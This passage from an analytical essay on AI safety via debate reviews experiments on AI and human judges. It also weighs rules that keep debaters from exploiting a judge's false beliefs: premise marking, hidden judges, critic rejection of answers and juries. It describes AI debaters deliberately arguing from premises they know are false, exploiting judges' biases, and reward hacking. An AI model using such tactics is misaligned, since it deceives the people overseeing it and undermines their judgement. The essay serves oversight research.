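| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Claude's fall from 13.1% to 8.1% is a drop from 26 correct answers out of 198 to 16, which could be chance. GPT-5.2's fall was larger and is unlikely to be chance. Claude's result also looks less like chance given seven further runs with panels of judges, most of which used only Claude. In all seven, judges with a false belief lost between 2 and 13 points of accuracy during the debate. Debate therefore seems to have pushed Claude and GPT-5.2 further towards whatever they had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead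 corrected many of its answers, though it still got four out of five wrong.

Claude responded differently to a single consultant. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned a true one. This is probably because it deferred to the consultant, who argued for the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the other half. In a debate, one side always argued for the belief Claude already had, so Claude could side with that debater and dismiss the other. Ruth could do the same in a debate about work orders if one debater relied on T.

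With smaller models, it is hard to separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the order of the arguments. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time after a debate if the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4% if it came second. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. In the 2025 experiment, Haiku instead favoured the second speaker in debates where the speakers took turns. AI judges should therefore see each debate in both orders, as they did in the 2026 experiment.

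Confidence was a useful guide to whether a human judge's answer was right, but it was misleading for Claude. Human judges who read a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. When Claude was assigned a false belief, it was less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Someone who kept only Claude's most confident verdicts would mostly have kept those that agreed with the assigned belief.

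An AI model told to hold a false belief differs somewhat from Ruth, who really believes T. Claude could usually give the right answer without an assigned belief. It was told to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. If it kept the false belief, it may have been playing its part well rather than failing to follow the argument. The way researchers assign beliefs could also matter. Rahman and colleagues gave some AI judges human-like personas, and those judges did better than both human judges and AI judges without personas.

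### Asking several judges

Ruth is one of several councillors, and some of the others may not believe T. To see whether a group would do better than one judge, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest for any method they tried with people. The votes came from people who had already taken part in other versions of the experiment, so the result isn't independent evidence that debate works.

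Voting helps less when most voters share a mistake. In the groups where most members started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

Letting people discuss the debate didn't make them more accurate. In one version, they talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

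Requiring AI judges to agree seemed to make them less accurate. Panels of three copies of Claude had a correct majority 49.0% of the time after the debate, but gave a correct joint answer only 44.0% of the time after they had to reach a consensus. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it couldn't agree, which happened in about 4% of cases and could account for much of the five-point drop. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy under any method.

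Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. On the all-Claude panels, judges in the minority with a true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, and those with a false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges on the mixed panels were also assigned varied personas, so we can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference.

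### Checking a belief and becoming surer of it

Ruth could also look up the evidence on deterrence herself instead of relying on the debaters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, give her a reason to be careful about how she does it. They asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

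After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Participants were right about 74% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this didn't help. Experts reviewed the lists GPT-4 had written for problems it got wrong, and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

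Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already thinks. Some of the rise may have been reasonable, because a person who has searched carefully and found nothing against an answer has some reason to trust it more. The participants' research was also of some use, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But many of them seem to have treated a failure to find a contradiction as proof. Ruth could reduce this risk by deciding before she searches what she would expect to find if T were false, such as towns that raised their penalties and saw no drop in theft.

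This experiment didn't include a debate, but an earlier one by the same researchers did. In it, 192 people talked to an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering difficult questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 69%. People who also read one short argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Neither side could reply to the other, so this result is weak evidence about a full debate.

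The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues raises the question of what to compare debate with. Its consultants had to defend whichever side the researchers assigned, so a judge who always trusted them would be wrong about half the time. An adviser that picks its own answer and is usually right is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with such an adviser based on a leading model.

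### Whether judges notice

A judge who recognises that a debater is exploiting her might discount its argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked people whether they had noticed anything like this. Each of 369 participants read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or another style meant to exploit a common bias. Participants gave a verdict and then answered questions about bias in the debate.

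Only 30% of people correctly identified the side that had used the manipulative style, and 11% identified the kind of bias it was meant to exploit. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the questions came after the verdict, so some people may have rejected a side for other reasons and then been more ready to call it biased.

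The participants also had an easier task than Ruth would. Jargon and padding are visible on the page, and anyone can learn to look for them. If a debater argues from T because Ruth believes it, she sees only a sensible argument from something she thinks is true. So we might expect even fewer judges to notice this tactic. A judge warned in advance, though, could do better than Liu and colleagues' participants, who had no warning.

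### The test these studies leave out

Each of the three studies below tests only part of the case in which a debater argues from a premise that it knows is false and knows the judge believes, and the judge has to notice that the debater is doing this.

| Study | Does the debater know what the judge believes? | Does the judge really hold the belief? | Do the researchers ask the judge about exploitation? |
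|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | It has a description of a judge | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes, for the human judges | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | No | The researchers didn't target a particular belief | Yes, but only about biased styles of argument |

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued that supersonic aircraft don't exist, though it almost certainly knows they do, so its argument probably rested on a premise it knew to be false. Many of the judges believed that premise. But Claude used it because the researchers required it to. The human results therefore show how hard it is to correct a false belief when one side happens to argue from it, and a debater that had deliberately looked for the judge's mistakes might have misled judges more.

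The debaters in these experiments had only their ordinary training, and training them to win debates could change how they treat a judge's beliefs. Carro and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Kenton and colleagues that training AI systems through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge.

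Researchers could run the missing test with the statements from the 2026 study. In half the debates, they could tell both debaters which general belief the judge holds, and let them choose their own premises. If judges with a false belief did worse in those debates, the false side probably used the information to exploit them. These judges might instead do better, because the honest debater would know which mistake to correct.

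After the verdict, the researchers could ask the judge whether either debater had argued from a premise that debater didn't believe. Some debates should contain no such argument, since otherwise a judge who always said yes would always be right. The researchers would also need to ask the debating model about the premise before the debate, when it had no reason to persuade anyone, to confirm that it knew the premise was false.

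The test would have to be larger than the existing ones. In the 2026 study, 45 people with a false general belief read a debate alone and answered the same question again, 44% of them correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 44% to 30%, researchers would need about 185 such people in each half of the experiment.

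## Debate rules that expose reliance on a false premise

The case for debate as an oversight method rests on the claim in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is right, a debater that builds its case on a falsehood will lose to an opponent that points out the falsehood, and debaters trained to win should learn to tell the truth. The paper says that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

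In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two AI systems recommend a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply tells the judge something she had overlooked and can easily accept. An opponent that attacks T has a harder job, because it has to tell Ruth that something she already believes is wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about this case too, and asked whether any reply could convince a judge when a debater opens with a falsehood she believes, since the reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but she doesn't.

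### When an opponent will attack the premise

Suppose one AI debater tells Ruth that work orders will deter more theft than jail because they are harsher. This argument assumes that harsher penalties deter more theft (T). The opposing debater has to defend jail and knows that T is false. Suppose it wins 30% of the time if it attacks T, and 45% of the time if it accepts T and argues that jail is harsher. To maximize its chance of winning, it will accept T. Ruth will then hear a debate about which penalty is harsher, and neither debater will tell her that harshness makes little difference to deterrence.

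The 30% could arise as follows. Say the attack convinces Ruth that T is false one time in four. When it does, the case for work orders loses its main support and jail wins 75% of the time. When it doesn't, the opponent has wasted its speeches and wins only 15% of the time. Its overall chance is:

(0.25 × 0.75) + (0.75 × 0.15) = 0.30

If the other figures stay the same, attacking T would have to convince Ruth half the time to do as well as arguing from it. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate, but the topics were unfamiliar and the rules required one debater to argue from the true belief. Ruth would probably be harder to persuade, and her debaters don't have to challenge T.

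Ruth can't safely take the opponent's silence as a sign that T is true, because the opponent has a reason to keep quiet even if it knows that T is false. That inference is sensible in another game that Irving and colleagues describe, in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can win by revealing that pixel, so choosing not to reveal it amounts to admitting that the claim is true. In Ruth's debate, no single observation would settle T so quickly.

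Organisers can change these incentives by having judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. The original proposal included this rule, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped it. If Ruth applied the rule, the opponent would win every time it convinced her that T was false, instead of 75% of the time. The attack would then be worthwhile if it convinced her at least about 35% of the time. But the rule could also make her reject work orders when they are the better policy for some other reason. And it wouldn't apply to a debater that says "you hold that harsher penalties deter", since that isn't a lie.

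Organisers could also stop requiring the opponent to defend jail. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, and allowed both to choose the same one. An opponent that also favoured work orders could attack T and recommend the orders for their effect on jobs and homes. Both debaters would then want the same vote, so the change would help only if Ruth rewarded the more truthful and useful case.

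*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of five model pairings, compared with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

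The critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what they said. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. If this applies to Ruth, an opponent's attack on T will help her only if the opponent knows more about deterrence than she does and she looks at the opponent's evidence instead of just noting that the debaters disagree. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond problems that a computer can check.

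Letting the debaters reply to each other had no measurable benefit in that experiment, but it may help in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), additional turns helped a weakened judge more than a normal one. When the first debater could answer its critic, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a normal judge without that answer. But an extra turn won't expose T if both debaters use it to argue about which penalty is harsher.

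### Marking each premise

Another rule would require debaters to mark every premise as either asserted or only attributed to the judge. The disclosure that Rawls asked for would then be part of the format. The case for work orders might begin:

> "Attributed to the judge: harsher penalties deter shoplifting. Asserted: sixty hours of supervised work is harsher than a week in jail."

The opponent would have to mark its premises too. If both debaters attributed T to Ruth, she would learn that both were relying on T without vouching for it, though they probably know more about deterrence than she does. She would then have a good reason to check T before voting, even though neither debater had attacked it.

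A debater may assert T without believing it, because a judge is likely to trust an asserted premise more. To discourage this, organisers could ask the model about deterrence before the debate, when it has nothing to win, and compare its answer with the mark. Suppose they check one asserted premise in three and turn a win into a loss when the answer and the mark don't match. If the checks are always accurate, the chance of winning for an opponent that asserts T falls from 45% to 30%, which is no better than attacking T. More frequent checks would make attacking T the better choice. Real checks would be less reliable, because they depend on the model's earlier answer revealing what it believes. Training could also teach the model to give the same false answer both times.

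A debater could avoid the checks by attributing every premise to the judge. Organisers could respond by requiring both debaters to say whether they themselves assert each factual premise on which a case depends. They could also ask how confident each debater is in the premise, as Irving and colleagues suggested for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. A debater could then say that it gives T a probability of 0.1, and its opponent could challenge the number. Judges would then have more to read, and Irving and colleagues warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

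Marking also misses unstated premises, such as the old man's belief that cold causes flu, because a debater could rely on one without having to mark it.

No experiment has yet shown whether judges would use the marks well. Liu and colleagues found that participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. But people who look for physical evidence may already be better at identifying culprits, so this doesn't show that telling everyone to look for it would help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists on which judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Judges could also use the checklist to record which premises a debater had attributed to them.

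### Hiding the judge

Organisers could instead hide the judge's identity from debaters. A debater that doesn't know Ruth holds T can't choose T for that reason, but it can still guess what a typical judge believes.

Suppose an argument from T wins 70% of the time with judges who hold T and 30% of the time with those who don't, while an argument about jobs and homes wins 50% of the time with anyone. A debater that knows Ruth holds T will argue from T. If it knows only that 40% of possible judges hold T, it can expect to win 46% of the time by arguing from T, so it should talk about jobs and homes. If 60% of them hold T, the argument from T wins 54% of the time and is the better choice. With these figures, hiding Ruth's identity protects her only if fewer than half of possible judges share her mistake.

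It also leaves her exposed to tactics that work on most people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, jargon, padding and other manipulative styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though they were not adapted to individual readers.

The secret may be hard to keep. If Ruth judges many of the debates used in training, the debaters can learn what she believes from which arguments win. Organisers would have to change judges often and remove clues about the judge's beliefs from the question and its background material.

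Hiding the judge's beliefs from debaters also makes honest argument harder. A debater that doesn't know Ruth holds T may not realise that it should correct her. It also can't find out whether she measures harshness by hours of lost liberty, whereas Amir could clear up that kind of misunderstanding by asking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* allowed judges to tell debaters their current beliefs and ask them questions, which a strict secrecy rule would prohibit.

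One compromise is to make both debaters submit their main arguments before Ruth tells them what she thinks. They could then answer her questions and correct her mistakes, but couldn't replace those arguments with ones chosen to suit her. An experiment in the 2018 paper gives this some distant support. An honest program and a lying one tried to convince an image classifier which digit a hidden picture showed, revealing six pixels between them. The honest program won 89% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74% when it didn't. Those programs were choosing pixels, though, so the result is only a hint about how commitment would affect arguments about punishment.

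### Letting the critic change the judge's answers

The rules so far depend on Ruth noticing a weak premise or an opponent convincing her that it is false. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule that needs neither. Irving wrote the paper for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

Irving starts with a debate in which one AI system, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate breaks a large question into smaller ones, and a human answers some of these. Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

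Under the rule he calls "Bob rejection", Bob picks a set of questions on which it may replace the human's answer with any answer it likes. Write μ for the distribution from which questions are drawn, and R(x) = 1 if Bob has chosen to reject the human's answer to question x. Bob's choices must satisfy:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

With unlimited computing power for both systems, Alice could win if and only if it had an argument that would survive errors on an ε-fraction of the questions. Bob can change whichever answers do the most damage to Alice's argument, so it doesn't have to know where the human is wrong.

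For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and ε is 2%, so Bob may change two answers. Alice argues for work orders using only T. Bob changes Ruth's answer to "Do harsher penalties deter shoplifting?" from yes to no, and the argument fails even if T is true.

Suppose Alice has three reasons for work orders, each sufficient on its own: deterrence, desert, and the jobs and homes that offenders keep. If each depends on a different answer, Bob can remove only two reasons when ε is 2%, so the third still supports her case. If ε were 3%, he could remove all three. He could do so even at 2% if all three also depended on a single shared answer, such as whether offenders would turn up for the work. In general, her case holds only if every set of answers Bob could change to defeat it has a total probability above ε.

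In the first example, the rule removes Alice's reason to offer a case that rests on T alone, however firmly Ruth believes T. Attacking T in front of Ruth won 30% of the time, but an opponent with Bob's power can always defeat such a case.

The drawback is that good arguments fail when they depend on a single premise. If excellent evidence on deterrence were the only thing favouring work orders, Alice couldn't establish that they were better. The case for jail might fail the same test, leaving Ruth without an answer. Irving and colleagues thought debaters should be able to argue that a question is too hard to settle, and that this was much safer than a successful lie. But a council has to do something, and if it can't decide, it will probably keep the penalty it already has.

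The rule is also in tension with their suggestion that a debater should lose once its opponent exposes a flaw in one of its arguments. That suggestion encourages Alice to offer only its safest argument, while the rejection rule encourages it to offer several. Alice could satisfy both by claiming only that at least one of its three reasons is good, in which case showing that T is false would not refute the claim.

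### Using a snapshot of the critic

Bob can't write down in advance which answers it would reject, because there may be too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever Alice's argument depends on a human answer, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject that answer. They restore Cliff to its original state after each question, so it can't adjust its choices as the debate goes on. Alice and Bob both know how Cliff will respond. Bob may replace any answer that Cliff rejects.

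To check that Cliff stays within the limit, the organisers ask it about a random sample of questions from μ. They would need several hundred questions to reliably tell a copy that rejects 2% from one that rejects 4%. With only 50 questions, the first would reject one on average and the second would reject two.

Irving says the weak point is that Cliff has to work out a lot in advance. It must recognise that deterrence will matter before Alice has argued about it. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices during the debate, but different branches of an argument can rely on overlapping questions, so Bob couldn't simply divide its allowance among the branches.

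### Choosing the questions and the error rate

The limit on rejected answers also depends on which questions count. These could be the questions people normally receive, or the questions that come up in debates once the AI systems have learned to play well. Irving points out that the two sets could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong.

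Suppose 2% of the questions Ruth normally hears are about deterrence, and she gets all of them wrong. Trained debaters have learned to ask about deterrence half the time. If the organisers apply a 2% limit to her normal questions, Bob can change every answer about deterrence. That covers all her mistakes but gives him control over half the answers in the debate. If they apply the limit to the debate questions, he can change only one in 25 of her wrong answers. The organisers can observe what debaters ask, but Irving notes that they may not know the mix of questions Ruth normally hears.

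The commenter Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wanted an assumption about human error that experiments could check, but many of the questions we'd want to ask have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replies that organisers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance by giving a team of experts plenty of time. If they know the distribution of questions, they can roughly estimate ε by comparing these answers with the usual judges' answers. Irving also suggests finding a practical value by raising ε until the system stops making progress on a useful task and then lowering it a little, but admits that this option "isn't amazing".

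The first part of the reply seems right for T. A council could ask researchers to review the evidence on deterrence and some other factual questions that come up in debates. The comparison would still miss any mistake the researchers shared with Ruth. The second part doesn't really answer Dai, because it finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, and people may make more mistakes than that. If Ruth is wrong on 5% of questions and the system stops being useful above 2%, lowering ε to 2% won't make it safe.

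Dai also worried that the rule might be too strict. He imagined replacing the human with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs eventually stop. Bob could reject every answer relevant to the program under debate, because these would be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Similarly, a 2% limit lets Bob change two of Ruth's answers in a pool of 100 questions but 200 in a pool of 10,000, which might include everything she knows about shoplifting. Irving's reply was about setting ε and doesn't resolve this problem.

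Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that ε isn't stable. People make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation tends to produce errors in a particular direction. A figure measured while Ruth calmly answered survey questions could therefore be too low for a debate where an AI system was trying to mislead her. The organisers would need to measure her errors under that kind of pressure.

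### Using a jury

A simpler response to one judge's mistake is to take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which was the first remedy Irving and colleagues listed for people who believe what they want to hear. How much the vote helps depends on how common the mistake is among judges.

Suppose each juror independently has a 40% chance of holding T. A majority of a five-person jury will then hold it 32% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, a majority will hold it 68% of the time. Larger juries make the difference greater:

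| Jurors | Chance that a majority hold T, if 40% of people do | Chance that a majority hold T, if 60% of people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

A jury therefore helps when only a minority of people make a mistake, but makes things worse when most people do. Keeping the judge's identity secret has much the same limitation, so combining the two wouldn't protect the council from a popular false belief.

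The figures also hold only if jurors form their beliefs independently. If all five had learned about deterrence from the same police report, they would probably be right or wrong together, and five votes would be little more reliable than one. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that panels of AI judges made from copies of one model tended to keep the majority's error.

A debate's format may also lead its jurors to make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A majority of five independent jurors with those rates would be right 73% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second. The speaking order may not explain the whole gap, because there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each. Organisers could guard against an order effect by running a second debate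 with the order reversed.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) make the most recent case for juries. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also stress that a jury has to withstand the most damaging claims a debater could find, which is harder than withstanding an average claim. For example, suppose a debater can choose among three false premises, each believed by 40% of people, and that these beliefs are independent. A single judge will believe at least one of the premises 78% of the time. A majority of a five-person jury will share at least one of them 68% of the time. The jury reduces the risk only slightly despite needing five times as many judges, though the debater would still have to work out which premise to use.

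A jury may be more useful for finding disputed premises than for outvoting them. Organisers could ask jurors about the main premises before the vote and require the debaters to defend any premise that a juror rejects. The debaters would then often have to defend T even when most jurors believe it. If 60% of people hold T, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five jurors rejects it, and if 90% hold it, the chance is still 41%. Debates would be long, however, since one stubborn juror could make the debaters defend premises that everyone else has good reason to accept.

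### When the premise is a value

These rules are easiest to justify for T, which is either true or false. They are harder to justify for D, Ruth's view that offenders should get what they deserve, because people who disagree about D may not agree on what would make either of them wrong.

Marking works nearly as well for D as for T. A debater can say that it attributes D to Ruth and doesn't assert it, and nobody has to settle whether desert matters. But Ruth should read the mark differently. If two well-informed debaters won't assert T, she has a reason to doubt it, whereas they may decline to assert D simply because they have different values or because their developers trained them not to take sides on moral questions.

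Hiding Ruth's values does more harm than hiding her factual mistakes. If the debate is meant to help her vote by values she has thought through, the debaters need to know what those values are. Otherwise they will appeal to whatever most people care about, and may never mention what people deserve. Secrecy makes more sense if the organisers want a verdict that people with many different values could accept.

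Bob's power to change answers is the hardest to carry over, because ε is meant to limit how often the judge is wrong. The organisers could reinterpret ε as the fraction of Ruth's value judgments that she would revise after more thought. Irving's suggestion of spending more time and effort would still make sense, since they could ask her again after she had considered difficult cases. But a value doesn't always need independent support. Someone might oppose flogging shoplifters only because it is cruel. If Bob could change the answer to "Is cruelty wrong?", that person's argument would fail, but it seems odd to say that they therefore need a second reason.

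Juries can vote on values, but the arithmetic no longer measures how well they avoid mistakes. If 60% of people care about desert, 68% of five-person juries will have a majority who do. That may represent the town fairly. But voting doesn't help with Neil's view that the council owes nothing to people born elsewhere, because if most jurors share that view, the vote will only confirm it.

Irving and colleagues doubted whether debate could persuade people to give up "initially wrong moral sentiments". They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether the bias shrinks as debates get longer. Researchers could do this for a bias that most people would disown, such as giving a harsher sentence to an offender with a foreign name. For questions of desert, they would first have to decide which answer counted as biased, and Amir and Ruth would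 disagree about that.
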